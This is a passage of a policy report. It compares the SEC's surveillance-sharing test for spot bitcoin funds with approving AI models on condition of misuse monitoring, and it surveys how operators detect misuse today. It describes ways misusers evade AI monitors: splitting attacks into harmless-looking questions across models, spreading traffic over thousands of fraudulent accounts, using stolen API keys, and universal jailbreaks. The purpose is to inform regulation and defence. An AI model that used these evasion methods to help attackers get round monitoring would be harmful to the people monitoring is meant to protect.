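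The SEC had a sensible argument available for treating spot and futures funds differently. If someone distorts bitcoin's spot price and CME's futures price does not follow, a fund that owns bitcoin changes in value, a futures fund does not, and the manipulation leaves no trace at CME. How much this matters depends on how often, and for how long, the two prices diverge. The SEC told the court that correlation did not prove that manipulation of one price would affect the other. The court replied that the prices were correlated because futures prices derive from spot prices, and that the SEC had offered no evidence that the two diverge.

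The SEC had also ruled that trading in Grayscale might become the main influence on CME's prices. It compared the trust's assets of about $30 billion with about $1.7 billion of open futures contracts. The court thought this was the wrong comparison because Grayscale owned no futures and could affect their price only by first moving the price of bitcoin. Over two years, Grayscale had taken in nearly $7 billion, while the total value of bitcoin had grown by $721 billion.

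### What the court left undecided

Grayscale had also argued, in a position close to Peirce's, that the test was unlawful because the Act requires rules that aim to prevent manipulation, not surveillance-sharing. The court declined to rule on this argument because the unequal treatment was enough reason to set the refusal aside. Jones Day's *Grayscale Scores Win Against the SEC* (2023) described the ruling as a rebuke that left the test in place.

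The judges sent Grayscale's application back to the SEC but did not order it to approve the fund. The SEC could have tried to refuse the application again with a better explanation. The judges also did not decide that bitcoin was free of manipulation, or that CME would detect any manipulation.

The 99.9% figure was also weaker than it sounded. The trading platform Coinbase had reported it in a letter, and the SEC later examined the calculation. Coinbase had compared one price a day over less than four months, and had apparently compared the prices themselves, not their changes. Two prices that both drift downwards for four months will look closely related even if their daily movements are unrelated. Daily prices also cannot show whether the two diverge for twenty minutes in the afternoon. But the SEC had not made these criticisms when they might have helped it in court.

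### Approval without a significant market

On 10 January 2024 the SEC approved eleven funds that would hold bitcoin, including Grayscale's. In its *Order Granting Accelerated Approval of Proposed Rule Changes* (2024), the SEC still did not accept that CME was a market of significant size for bitcoin. It used the resistance route instead, without accepting that bitcoin was unusually hard to manipulate. The "other means" of preventing manipulation were the same surveillance-sharing agreements with CME, now supported by a study of how closely bitcoin's spot price and the CME futures price moved together.

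One applicant had supplied a correlation study, and the SEC's staff did their own to check it. They compared changes in bitcoin's price on Coinbase and Kraken, two large American platforms, with changes in the price of the CME contract closest to expiry, over intervals of an hour, five minutes and one minute. The data ran from March 2021 to October 2023, and the staff repeated the calculation for successive three-month periods to see whether the relationship held.

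| Interval | Coinbase and CME, whole period | Kraken and CME, whole period | Lowest three-month result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hour | 98.4% | 98.4% | 95.0% |
| Five minutes | 94.6% | 94.2% | 84.0% |
| One minute | 77.1% | 76.9% | 67.9% |

The SEC concluded that manipulation affecting the spot price would probably affect CME's price in a similar way, and that CME's surveillance could help detect it. It noted that correlation does not show which price moves first or whether one causes the other to move. It had refused Grayscale in 2022 partly for lack of evidence on those two points.

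The approval also changed what the SEC expected from surveillance. The original test was meant to ensure that CME's records would contain the manipulator's name. Correlation shows only that CME's price will move. If the trader in the earlier example bid up bitcoin on an overseas platform, arbitrageurs would respond by buying futures, and the futures price would jump. If BZX then asked CME who had bought futures at that moment, it would get a list of arbitrageurs. BZX would have better evidence that something had happened but might still not know who did it.

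Nasdaq and BZX had at first expected to get data on bitcoin trades more directly, through agreements with Coinbase. Critics such as the advocacy group Better Markets objected that Coinbase handled only a small part of the world's bitcoin trading and was not registered with the SEC or the CFTC. The exchanges dropped the agreements from their final applications, and the SEC said the agreements were not part of its reasoning.

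The commissioners split 3–2, with chair Gary Gensler casting the deciding vote, according to Morrison Foerster's *Don't Get Too Excited, but the SEC Approved Bitcoin ETPs*. In his *Statement on the Approval of Spot Bitcoin Exchange-Traded Products*, Gensler said the court ruling was what had changed since the SEC's more than 20 refusals, and called approval "the most sustainable path forward". He limited the decision to bitcoin and said the SEC was not endorsing bitcoin itself. He added that it was speculative and volatile, and that criminals used it for ransomware and money laundering.

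Peirce voted for approval but disputed the official reasons. In *Out, Damned Spot! Out, I Say!*, she wrote that the only material change since the last refusal was "a judicial rebuke". The dates support her, since the SEC refused VanEck's fund in March 2023, when about two years of the price data in its own study already existed. She also objected that the SEC had never required a correlation test for other commodity funds, and that it had meanwhile pushed small investors towards futures funds, which were more complex and could cost more. Commissioner Mark Uyeda also voted for approval, but Katten's *See Spot Run* reports that he thought the SEC was still applying its significant-market test arbitrarily.

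### Crenshaw's case against approval

Caroline Crenshaw, one of the two commissioners who voted no, made the fullest argument for continued refusal. In her *Statement Dissenting from Approval of Proposed Rule Changes*, she accepted that similar cases deserve similar treatment but argued that these cases were different. Regulated firms trade bitcoin futures with each other on an American exchange that a federal agency oversees, while bitcoin itself trades on platforms around the world, many with little or no regulation. If the SEC found fraud on one of those platforms, she wrote, investors might have no remedy.

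This is a good objection to relying on surveillance in general, since an investigation doesn't deter people whom investigators can't reach. It is less convincing as a way to distinguish the two kinds of fund. CME's futures settle at a price taken from bitcoin platforms, so the holders of a futures fund are also exposed to a manipulator whom investigators can't reach.

Crenshaw's criticism of the correlation study was more damaging. The SEC had not said what level of correlation was high enough, or why. It had used two platforms that made their data easy to obtain, and these might not represent the rest. She cited an estimate by Lin William Cong and colleagues that regulated platforms, including Coinbase, still handled less than 3% of spot trades in mid-2022. That figure probably understates the regulated platforms' importance, because the same researchers found that much of the trading reported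 on other platforms was fake.

Crenshaw also noticed that the correlation weakened over shorter intervals, although many manipulation schemes last only minutes. Squaring the correlation gives the share of one price's variation that is associated with the other's. That share was about 97% over an hour, but only about 59% over a minute, and 46% in the weakest three months. Some of this drop is harmless, since trades on two markets rarely happen at the same instant, but the rest could include brief price gaps caused by a manipulator. Crenshaw asked whether the moments when the prices diverged might themselves be signs of fraud, in which case CME's surveillance would be least informative when an exchange needed it most. She cited research showing that gaps between spot and futures prices persisted, and widened after thefts of bitcoin.

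How serious this is depends on how manipulators behave. The Tether effects that Griffin and Shams found played out over hours, which would give the futures market plenty of time to react. A two-minute jump would barely affect the value of a fund that averages prices over an hour, as VanEck had proposed. But someone trading the fund's shares could still profit from a short jump, because the share price responds at once. The SEC's study could not settle the question because it measured ordinary price movements and did not examine any known cases of manipulation.

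Crenshaw also doubted that the relationship would last, because popular funds might make the spot market so much larger than the futures market that watching CME would reveal little. This was a real possibility, as investors traded $4.6 billion of the new funds' shares on the first day, according to the Mutual Fund Directors Forum's *SEC Approves Spot Bitcoin Exchange-Traded Products* (2024).

Beyond manipulation, Crenshaw worried that more trading might make it easier for criminals to move money and harder for other parts of government to follow it. The collapse of the cryptocurrency platform FTX in 2022 had done little harm to ordinary markets, and she feared that the funds would connect those markets to cryptocurrency, so that the next collapse could spread. In its order, the SEC replied to such objections by saying that it was legally required to approve a rule that met the Act's requirements.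 That is a weak answer to Crenshaw, because one of those requirements is to protect the public interest.

Crenshaw and Peirce both feared that the public would mistake approval of a fund for approval of the bitcoin market. Peirce concluded that the SEC should stop evaluating the market, while Crenshaw thought it should not approve funds whose underlying market nobody was supervising.

### How much manipulation there was

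Crenshaw's dissent collected much of the research behind the SEC's worries. Its best-known number came from Bitwise, a sponsor, which told the SEC in March 2019 that about 95% of the bitcoin trading data many people relied on was "fake and/or non-economic". Later estimates were lower. In 2022, Forbes analyzed 157 platforms and judged that 51% of reported daily bitcoin volume was probably bogus. Cong and colleagues studied 29 platforms and four cryptocurrencies, and estimated that wash trades made up an average of 77.5% of volume on unregulated platforms.

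Fake volume does not by itself show that the price was false. Bitwise used its estimate to argue for its fund, saying that the genuine market was small, identifiable and orderly. If Bitwise was right, CME's futures market was much larger relative to genuine spot trading than the published figures implied, which should have helped applicants show that CME was significant. But fake trades also weaken an argument that the court accepted in Grayscale's favour. The judges called bitcoin a deep and liquid market and cited a comment letter that put its daily trading at about $45 billion. If that total came from the platforms' own reports, much of it may have been fake.

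Gandal and colleagues (2018) concluded that manipulation probably caused bitcoin's rise past $1,000 in 2013. Fratrič and colleagues (2022) simulated the market of late 2017 and found that the price would have been very unlikely to climb so high without fraud. This agrees with what Griffin and Shams found in blockchain records, though a simulation depends on assumptions about how traders behave. At the trial of FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, a former colleague's testimony suggested that Bankman-Fried might have tried to hold bitcoin below $20,000.

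In 2018 Peirce supported approving the Winklevoss trust partly because New York's financial regulator supervised Gemini, the platform that would have set the trust's price. In 2022 the CFTC sued Gemini, alleging that it had misled the agency about how easily someone could manipulate a proposed bitcoin futures contract.

The SEC therefore had good reason to worry about bitcoin in both 2018 and 2024. But all of this research predates the funds, and most of it concerns early price surges or poorly regulated platforms. It does not show that anyone manipulated the shares of a bitcoin fund, or that CME's surveillance would have missed such manipulation.

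### What remains of surveillance-sharing

Crenshaw had predicted that sponsors of riskier products would soon claim that the 2024 decision tied the SEC's hands. In September 2025 the SEC stopped requiring a separate decision for many commodity funds, including those that hold cryptocurrencies. Under the SEC's *Order Granting Accelerated Approval of Proposed Rule Changes* (2025), an exchange may list a fund without applying first if each commodity in it meets at least one of these criteria:

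- The commodity trades on a market that belongs to the Intermarket Surveillance Group, and the exchange can get information about that trading.
- Futures on the commodity have traded for at least six months on a market regulated by the CFTC, and the exchange has a comprehensive surveillance-sharing agreement with that market.
- A fund registered under the stricter Investment Company Act, with at least 40% of its value exposed to the commodity, already trades on a national stock exchange.

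Funds that promise a multiple or the inverse of the commodity's return do not qualify. Sponsors must publish holdings, prices and trading volumes. An exchange must still apply to the SEC if a fund fails all three criteria.

Two of the three still require surveillance-sharing, but the requirement is much easier to meet. An exchange no longer has to show that a manipulator would need to use the futures market, that the fund would not dominate futures prices, or that spot and futures prices move together. Six months of futures trading is now enough, whatever the volume. Since futures exchanges can usually certify their own new contracts, the SEC has also given up much of its control over when a new commodity becomes eligible.

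The SEC has also relaxed its limits on the funds' design. The 2024 bitcoin funds could create and redeem shares only for cash, which Peirce had criticised as costly for investors. In another *Order Granting Accelerated Approval of Proposed Rule Changes*, the SEC let certain bitcoin and ether funds exchange shares directly for the coins.

The new system is close to what Peirce wanted in 2018. The SEC approves an exchange's general rules and its programme for monitoring trades in this type of fund, then leaves individual listings to the exchange. The criterion based on an existing fund comes closest to her position. It does not require surveillance sharing and applies only on the day of listing, so a fund that qualifies this way can keep trading even if the older fund closes.

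## When can monitoring stand in for a safe product?

Monitoring can justify releasing a product that people are able to misuse if it brings the expected harm below the product's benefits. A simple formula gives the expected loss from misuse over a year:

> Expected loss = attempts × (1 − share deterred) × chance of success × loss per success × (1 − chance of detection in time × chance that detection stops the harm)

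A regulator following this rule would approve the product if its benefit, less the cost of monitoring, exceeded the expected loss. Intrinsic safety mainly lowers an attacker's chance of success, because an attacker who gets little help from an AI model will usually fail. Monitoring works through deterrence, detection and intervention, so a regulator who lets it replace intrinsic safety accepts a higher chance of success in return for improvements in those three.

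In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) build a similar calculation for an AI assistant. They multiply the number of attempts by the damage per success and by the chance of success, which rises with the time an attacker spends. Safeguards work by making attacks take longer. Suppose someone needs 40 hours to get a set of harmful answers from an unprotected model, and another 100 hours to get past the filters and replace banned accounts. Then 140 hours with the protected model give the same chance of success as 40 with the unprotected one, and many people will give up before then. The formula above treats detection and stopping separately because a monitoring condition would have to set a standard for each.

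### Two illustrations

The figures in this table are illustrations, not estimates. In one case, criminals use a hosted model to break into company networks. In the other, small groups use it to attempt a catastrophe. In both cases, the model brings $50 million a year in benefits and monitoring costs $5 million, which leaves a net benefit of $45 million.

| | Network break-ins | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
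| Attempts per year | 1,000 | 2 |
| Chance of success | 1% | 0.1% |
| Loss per success | $10 million | $100 billion |
| Expected loss without monitoring | $100 million | $200 million |
| Share deterred | 30% | None |
| Detected in time | 60% | 60% |
| Stopped once detected | 80% | 80% |
| Expected loss with monitoring | $36.4 million | $104 million |
| Decision | Approve, with monitoring | Refuse |

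Without monitoring, the regulator should refuse the model in the break-in case, because the $100 million loss exceeds the $50 million benefit. Monitoring deters 300 of the 1,000 attempts, and the operator prevents 48% of the remaining loss (60% × 80%). Approval depends on deterrence as well as detection, because if nobody were deterred, the same detection would leave a loss of $52 million, which still exceeds the benefit.

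In the catastrophe case, the same monitoring is far from good enough. To bring the loss below $45 million, the operator must prevent more than 77.5% of it by detecting and stopping attempts. An operator that stops 80% of the attempts it detects would have to detect about 97% of all attempts. An operator that stops only 75% could not meet the standard even if it detected every attempt.

The two cases also differ in how soon a regulator would discover a mistake. Three or four break-ins a year succeed even with monitoring, so if the operator had exaggerated its detection rate, the regulator would see too many within a year or two. The catastrophe would happen about once in 960 years, so decades without one would be almost no evidence that the monitoring works. Nobody would know if the true chance of success were 1% instead of 0.1%, which would make the expected loss $1.04 billion. Staged attacks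 can provide some of the missing evidence. Clymer and colleagues would have the developer pay outsiders to get past the safeguards and record how long they take. They call their inputs highly uncertain, and warn that very cautious estimates could amount to "crying wolf".

The rule also treats a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $100 billion as no worse than losing $100 million for certain. Anyone who thinks the gamble is worse should ask for better monitoring than the formula requires.

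### When the law should step in

Economists who study law have analysed the closely related choice of how early the authorities should intervene. Shavell (2003), in *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law*, distinguishes intervention before an act, after an act whether or not it does harm, and after harm. His example of the earliest kind is a fence around a reservoir. People who pollute the water are hard to catch, so keeping everyone out may be cheaper and more effective than punishing polluters.

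Refusing to approve an AI model keeps people out, like the fence, while suing an attacker comes after the harm. A monitoring condition falls in between because it lets people use the model and responds to what they do. Shavell mentions a variation that fits this well, in which police prevent a shooting because the person has already brandished the gun. Similarly, an operator who sees a request for working ransomware can act before the ransomware reaches a hospital.

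In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1983) named four factors that determine the choice between safety rules and lawsuits: who knows more about the risk, whether the person responsible could pay for the harm, whether they would face a lawsuit at all, and what each system costs to run. Neither tool suits AI misuse well. A regulator knows little in advance about who will misuse a model, which is a reason to wait and rely on lawsuits. But many misusers are hard to find and could never pay for the harm, which is a reason to act early through safety rules. In *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, Shavell (1984) concluded that when regulators lack information and some culprits escape paying, neither tool is always better and using both is generally best.

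The case for approval with monitoring over either approval or punishment alone depends on four conditions. The harm must be slow enough to interrupt, someone must be able to identify and deter the misusers, the operator must be able to withdraw access, and misusers must not have an equally good substitute.

### Time to interrupt the harm

An operator has to notice misuse, decide what to do and act before the attacker has everything they need. Clymer and colleagues simulate what happens when someone finds a universal jailbreak, a trick that makes a model answer any harmful request. With their example figures, the risk takes three months to exceed the acceptable level, because attackers need time to turn answers into a working plan. A developer that repairs its safeguards or restricts access within one month would therefore act in time.

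They add that a month would be too slow if the jailbreak let someone cause large-scale harm within days, and that their argument is hard to make for harms that take only a few requests. Someone who needs only one answer can get it before anyone reads the log, and will still have it after the account is closed. An automatic filter can block the answer without that delay, but only if it recognises the request the first time.

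### People who can be found and have something to lose

Shavell (2003) gives an example that shows why it helps to catch attempts as well as successful attacks. An act gains someone 50 and has a 10% chance of causing harm of 1,000. If the law punishes only the harm, it deters only people with at least 500 to lose. If the law penalizes every such act by 100, it deters anyone with at least 50 to lose. Logs make the second approach possible for AI misuse because they record failed attempts.

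This works only if the operator or the police can connect an account to a person, and that person fears the penalty. A domestic fraudster may well fear it, but someone who expects to die in the attack will not, nor will a government's hackers working from abroad. Clymer and colleagues limit their argument to novices with less than $30,000 to spend, which leaves out criminal companies and states. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rated twenty ways of monitoring, verifying or restricting the use of models after release. Fifteen rely on technology that commercial providers already use, but Ansari judged none of the twenty adequate against a state running a model itself.

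### Access that someone can take away

Withdrawal can mean closing one person's account or taking the whole product off the market. Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani (2018), in *Regulation with Experimentation*, study the second. In their model a regulator does not know whether a product is good or bad, and evidence arrives gradually, first from tests and then from use. The best policy sets three levels of confidence that the product is good:

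- If confidence falls below the lowest level during testing, the regulator rejects the product.
- If it rises above the highest level, the regulator approves the product. Between the two, testing continues.
- After approval, the regulator withdraws the product if confidence falls below a level that lies between the other two.

Keeping a product on the market can therefore require less confidence in its safety than releasing it did. Without regulation, the firm in this model would release its product immediately and never withdraw it, because it does not bear all the harm the product causes.

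This reasoning supports a monitoring condition for products whose harm builds up gradually. In the main version of the model, a bad product does damage at a steady rate until it is withdrawn. Network break-ins roughly fit that description, but a catastrophe does not, because it may be the first clear evidence that the product is bad. Henry and colleagues also observe that even drugs are difficult to monitor after approval, which keeps regulators from withdrawing them in time.

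Withdrawal becomes harder as people come to rely on a product. Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2024), in *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*, analyse activities, such as mergers, whose effects become clear only after they begin and which are costly to undo. They find that a regulator should sometimes promise not to reopen its decision. A hospital that has built its records system around a hosted model would welcome such a promise, but a monitoring condition works only if the regulator can reopen its decision. The issue hardly arises for an open-weight model, since nobody can take back the copies.

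The operator also needs a reason to look for misuse. *Regulation and responsible innovation* (Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus, 2026) models a firm that can investigate its product's harms before release and a regulator that can fine the firm or ban the product afterwards. If the regulator allows products whose harms are unknown and fines firms once the harms are discovered, a firm gains nothing by investigating. An AI company that searches its logs carefully faces a similar problem, because each case it finds is evidence for withdrawing its approval. A regulator would do better to punish the company for failing to look than for what it finds. Figueroa and colleagues also conclude that a regulator should be able to ban a product without proof of harm when the expected harm is very large. Their analysis concerns products that firms cannot easily modify, but it is consistent with refusing approval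 in the catastrophe case.

### Marginal risk and substitutes

The calculation so far counts every successful attack as caused by the model, but some would have happened anyway, with the help of a search engine, a rival model or a skilled accomplice. Marginal risk is the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do with other tools. Clymer and colleagues calculate it by subtracting the risk without the AI assistant from the risk with it.

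If the 1,000 criminals in the break-in case could use another tool with a 0.6% chance of success, they would cause $60 million of losses even if the regulator refused the model. An unmonitored release would add $40 million, less than the $50 million benefit, so the regulator should approve the model with or without monitoring. Monitoring would still be worth its $5 million cost. If everyone it deters or stops switches to the other tool, it would cut the added loss from $40 million to about $14.6 million.

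If an unmonitored tool were available and just as good, refusing to approve the model would prevent no misuse, and blocking requests would prevent little, because attackers could make the same requests elsewhere. Monitoring would then help mainly by identifying attackers, which would give police a chance to catch those who chose the monitored service anyway.

NTIA, the telecommunications agency in the US Department of Commerce, used marginal risk as its test for open-weight models in 2024. It found too little evidence either to justify restricting them then or to rule out restrictions later, and recommended that the government actively monitor the risks. This is a weaker safeguard than a monitoring condition, because the government would track risks across the whole field but could not see or stop any particular user.

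A regulator who considers only the marginal risk of each release can also miss how small increases add up. Ten releases that each raise an attacker's chance of success by a tenth will together multiply it by about 2.6. A regulator can avoid this by comparing each new model with the tools available on a fixed date as well as with the latest ones.

### The SEC's test, term by term

Ansari considers the rules against money laundering the closest comparison to AI monitoring, because banks check millions of small transactions and report suspicious ones. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites the same rules, along with cybersecurity and social media moderation, as more mature fields from which AI monitoring could learn. But banks need no permission for each transfer, whereas the SEC used surveillance to decide whether a product could be sold. The table applies the SEC's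 bitcoin test to AI. That comparison is this report's own analysis.

| SEC's test for bitcoin funds | Counterpart for an AI model |
|---|---|
| Would a manipulator probably have to trade on the other market? | Would a misuser probably have to use a service that someone monitors? |
| Is the fund unlikely to be the main influence on prices there? | Can the monitors cope with the traffic the new model brings? |
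| Can the exchange get trading, clearing and customer records? | Can whoever investigates get requests, payment records and identities? |
| Does a public authority regulate the other market? | Does a public authority inspect the monitoring? |
| Does the asset have unusual resistance to manipulation? | Is the model of little use to an attacker even when nobody is watching? |

The condition in the first row is a chokepoint. Shavell's example of easy prevention is a tollgate at a tunnel, which can turn back vehicles carrying hazardous materials. It works because the drivers have to use the tunnel. The SEC looked for its chokepoint at CME, the futures exchange, and did not expect to find it on the exchange that listed the fund. An AI regulator could likewise look beyond the developer to the cloud host, or to a supplier outside AI. For example, someone trying to make a virus might have to order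 DNA from a company that can check the order.

Ansari thinks cloud platforms are best placed to monitor misuse. Ansari rates ten of the twenty methods as central tools for a platform that hosts other companies' models, compared with seven for a national regulator and one for an industry regulating itself. A platform can identify the customer, count the requests, filter the answers and cut off access, whoever made the model. All ten methods become ineffective when someone runs a model on their own hardware.

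Whether a misuser has to use a monitored service also depends on the alternatives. If the only model good enough for an attack is hosted, attackers have to go through its operator. Once they can download a comparable model, they can avoid the monitoring, even if the hosted service hasn't changed. An approval that relies on attackers having no alternative should therefore expire, or at least come up for review when such a model appears.

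### Too much traffic to watch

The SEC worried that a popular fund would dominate prices on the market meant to provide an independent check on it. A popular AI model could similarly overwhelm the people who review suspicious conversations.

Suppose the 700 remaining attempts in the break-in case are hidden among a billion conversations. Software flags 60% of the attempts, along with one in 10,000 innocent conversations, so reviewers must find about 420 real cases among roughly 100,000 false alarms. If they read them all, the operator detects 60% of attempts. Now suppose the developer releases a new model that brings ten times the traffic but no more criminals. If the developer hires no more reviewers, the existing ones can read only a tenth of the flagged conversations, and detection falls to about 6%. Even if the same share of criminals gave up, the expected loss would rise from $36.4 million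 to about $67 million, and the regulator should no longer approve the model.

An operator applying for approval should therefore have to show how much traffic it can monitor. A regulator could limit the number of users until the operator adds monitoring capacity. The SEC had no obvious way to impose a similar limit on a fund.

### What would count as resistance

The closest AI counterpart to the SEC's resistance route is what Clymer and colleagues call an "inability" safety case, an argument that a model cannot give attackers meaningful help. They contrast it with their own kind of argument, that safeguards prevent a model from giving help it could otherwise provide.

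Training a model to refuse would not be enough for this route if an attacker can get the weights and undo the training. The developer would need to show that skilled people who had removed the refusals still did little better with the model than with existing tools. Removing dangerous material from the training data could help the developer meet this standard. Moonshot's filtering of Kimi K3.1 Pro would not have been enough, since the released model was still much better at exploiting software flaws than its predecessor.

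If an AI regulator copied the SEC's demand for "novel and beyond" resistance, a new model would need some protection that no other model had. Marginal risk is a more sensible standard, because a model that adds almost nothing to an attacker's chances is acceptable even if its protections are not novel.

### Where the comparison is weakest

The SEC relied on arbitrage to make manipulation on foreign platforms show up at CME, but AI has no equivalent mechanism. A request to an unmonitored AI model leaves no trace at a monitored one, so AI monitors can see only the activity on their own service and whatever investigators can learn from any attack that follows.

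Harm from manipulation is also mostly financial. A court can order a manipulator to repay the money, and investigators can spend a year assembling the evidence. The SEC could therefore accept monitoring that only traced culprits. In the formula, that means setting the chance of stopping the harm to zero and relying entirely on deterrence. The break-in case would then pass only if more than 55% of criminals gave up. The catastrophe case would pass only if more than 77.5% of would-be mass killers gave up for fear of prosecution, and it is hard to believe that so many would. For the worst harms, an AI rule has to require operators to interrupt misuse, which the SEC never required of an exchange.

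Misuse is easier to disguise in text than in trading. A market manipulator can hide behind several accounts but must still make real purchases to move the price, and those purchases appear in the records. Someone seeking help with an attack can divide the work into harmless-looking questions, put them to different models, say they are for a training course, and get answers that are just as useful. Clymer and colleagues note that when there are many routes to a harm, a developer may struggle to put together a set of test requests that represents them all.

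The SEC could also rely on CME, which a federal agency already supervised. Carpenter and Ezell say that approval regulation depends on "institutions of detection", and they compare AI companies with banks. US agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, but nothing similar exists for AI developers. Law professor Kevin Frazier, whose paper appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026), writes that existing government systems are unsuited to detecting AI's risks or judging the safeguards companies adopt.

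The missing institutions could develop. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper about detecting AI systems that escape human control, suggests that AI providers share warning signs voluntarily, as financial companies do to catch fraud. This resembles a surveillance-sharing agreement, but AI providers would exchange signs of unusual activity without exposing proprietary data, whereas the SEC insisted on access to customers' identities. Two developers might learn that someone was dividing an attack between them and still not know who. The paper notes that the financial schemes took years to attract enough members.

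According to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), the Trump administration was considering an independent AI regulator that would report to the SEC. It would be modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), an industry body that supervises American brokers. The plan was mainly about vetting models, but such a regulator could also inspect a developer's monitoring. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader...*, argues from the history of finance that bodies of this kind can play a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight. That caution applies strongly to monitoring, because the companies that would pay for the inspections would also lose customers if an inspection went badly.

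### Which criticisms of the SEC carry over

Peirce's objection that the SEC should judge only an exchange's own rules has little force against hosted AI models. The operator is responsible for the service where the misuse happens, so a regulator who examines its monitoring is not judging a market that someone else runs. The objection does apply if approval depends on the cooperation of cloud hosts or rival developers, because an applicant could then lose its approval through a decision it does not control.

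Her complaint about a standard that nobody could meet applies fully to AI. A regulator that asked only for "adequate" monitoring could also refuse one applicant after another. It could instead publish a required detection rate, a maximum response time and the staged attacks it will use to check them. The 77.5% in the catastrophe case is an example of what such a requirement might look like, although applicants could dispute the inputs.

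Peirce also argued that refusing the funds kept out the investors who would have improved the market. Refusing to deploy an AI model can likewise hold back monitoring, because operators learn what misuse looks like by watching real users. NTIA similarly warned that prohibiting the release of open-weight models would limit the evidence available to researchers and regulators. This argument is good for harms like the break-ins, where mistakes are tolerable, but it is a poor reason to experiment with a model that might help someone cause a catastrophe. Releasing such a model first to a small group of identified users would give operators some of the same experience at less risk.

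### Treating equivalent products alike

The appeals court's objection to unequal treatment in the Grayscale case is the criticism most likely to matter for AI. An AI regulator could use the formula to avoid the same mistake. Under the formula, a difference between two products justifies treating them differently only if it changes the benefit, the cost of monitoring or one of the quantities that determine the expected loss.

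The difference between a hosted model and a downloadable copy of it passes this test. The weights may be identical, but the operator can detect and stop misuse only of the hosted model. The SEC could not show a comparable difference between bitcoin and bitcoin futures. A regulator would still have to consider whether a particular open-weight model adds enough risk to justify refusing it.

A distinction based on the computing power used to train a model is harder to defend. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, point to OpenAI's o3-mini, a small model that matched the company's full-size o1 in mathematics and coding only a few months after o1 appeared. They think such small models are unlikely to have crossed the threshold common in proposed laws. A rule requiring monitoring only above such a threshold could cover one product and exempt another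 that was just as useful to an attacker.

Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead apply the rules to companies that spend more than a certain amount on AI research or computing. This partly suits monitoring, which depends on a company's staff and procedures. But if a small company offered an equally capable model, the same inequality could arise, and misusers would have good reason to use that model.

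A regulator would have the most trouble with a new open-weight model that is only as capable as an older one people have already downloaded. Refusing the new model would look unfair to its developer and prevent little harm. But if the regulator approves it for those reasons, one early mistake, or one release from a country with no such rule, sets the standard for everyone afterwards. The SEC was in much the same position after it approved the futures funds.

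### Average detection rates

Crenshaw worried that a high average correlation could hide the moments of manipulation. An average detection rate for AI misuse could similarly hide serious failures if skilled attackers are both the most harmful and the hardest to detect.

Suppose that 10 of the 1,000 attempts in the break-in case come from expert groups that account for half of the $100 million expected loss. Monitoring doesn't deter these groups, and the operator detects only 10% of their attempts. The figures for the other 990 attempts stay the same. The overall detection rate is still about 59%, and the share deterred is still almost 30%. But the expected loss with monitoring rises from $36.4 million to $64.2 million, well above the $45 million net benefit. A regulator that saw only the overall rates would approve a model it should refuse, so it needs separate detection rates for the most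 capable attackers.

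## How much AI misuse can be detected today?

The illustrations above assumed that an operator detects 60% of attempts to misuse its model. The published evidence gives no reliable figure for any large AI service, and developers would struggle to calculate one because they cannot count the misuse they miss. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) concludes that safeguards still fail in some contexts and that little evidence shows how well they work in real use. Developers also vary in how much they disclose.

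GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, a review from August 2026, describes five defences that developers can use: filtering a model's training data, training it further to behave safely, testing it before release, controlling who gets access, and monitoring what people do with it. The review classes only access control and monitoring as deployment-level measures.

### From a flagged request to a banned account

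Monitoring of a hosted model usually begins with classifiers, small AI systems that check requests and answers as they pass through the operator's servers. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes how Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests to Claude Fable 5, one of its most capable models. The company blocks requests for ransomware and other obvious attacks. It also blocks much of the help that professional testers would use when a company hires them to break into its own network, because criminals want the same help. It is more permissive about lower-risk work, such as scanning public systems, and everyday tasks, such as fixing bugs.

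A classifier may miss misuse that is harmful only because of facts outside the conversation. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a China-based studio that used Claude to run fake profiles on more than 20 dating apps. The studio's instructions looked like those for an ordinary role-playing service, and no single exchange showed that the apps charged people to talk to partners who did not exist.

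Reviewing days or weeks of an account's activity can reveal a purpose that individual requests do not. One China-based user used Claude to help build software for planning attacks on air defences. The software grew to about 16 modules and went through 12 versions, and partway through, the user changed the default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan. In another case, a buyer in Russia asked for help with price enquiries, tender documents and supplier searches, which Anthropic describes as "individually mundane". But the buyer had also used Claude to write briefings describing the purchases as a way around European trade controls.

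Account review works less well when someone spreads misuse across several accounts or companies' models, because each account or company has only part of the evidence. The largest campaign to copy Claude's abilities that Anthropic has measured peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts, according to CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*. That is an average of fewer than 860 exchanges a day per account, which a busy software company could easily match. Account review also depends on stored conversations. Some services don't keep them, to protect customers' confidentiality, so an investigator who becomes suspicious later can't review them.

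Identity checks can connect an account to a person or company. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists user verification and tiered access among the controls developers can use. But the person using an account may not be the one who opened it. Criminals linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters stole an organisation's key to an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack others. A French-speaking activist used only stolen keys to run a month-long campaign against European political parties. In both cases, the activity appeared to come from the keys' rightful owners.

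Verifying someone's name also does not show what they intend. The biologists in Anthropic's report are working scientists, and the company does not allege that they meant harm. Their cases show how monitoring handles potentially dangerous research, but they may not be cases of deliberate misuse.

Human investigators can combine these kinds of evidence. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, its investigators get leads from detection tools, enforcement staff, outside partners and public sources. Investigators can also follow leads outside the AI service. In OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), an inquiry into AI-generated social media posts led to a supposedly Israel-based think tank. Its website contained copied academic work and an index of national "sovereignty" that flattered Russia.

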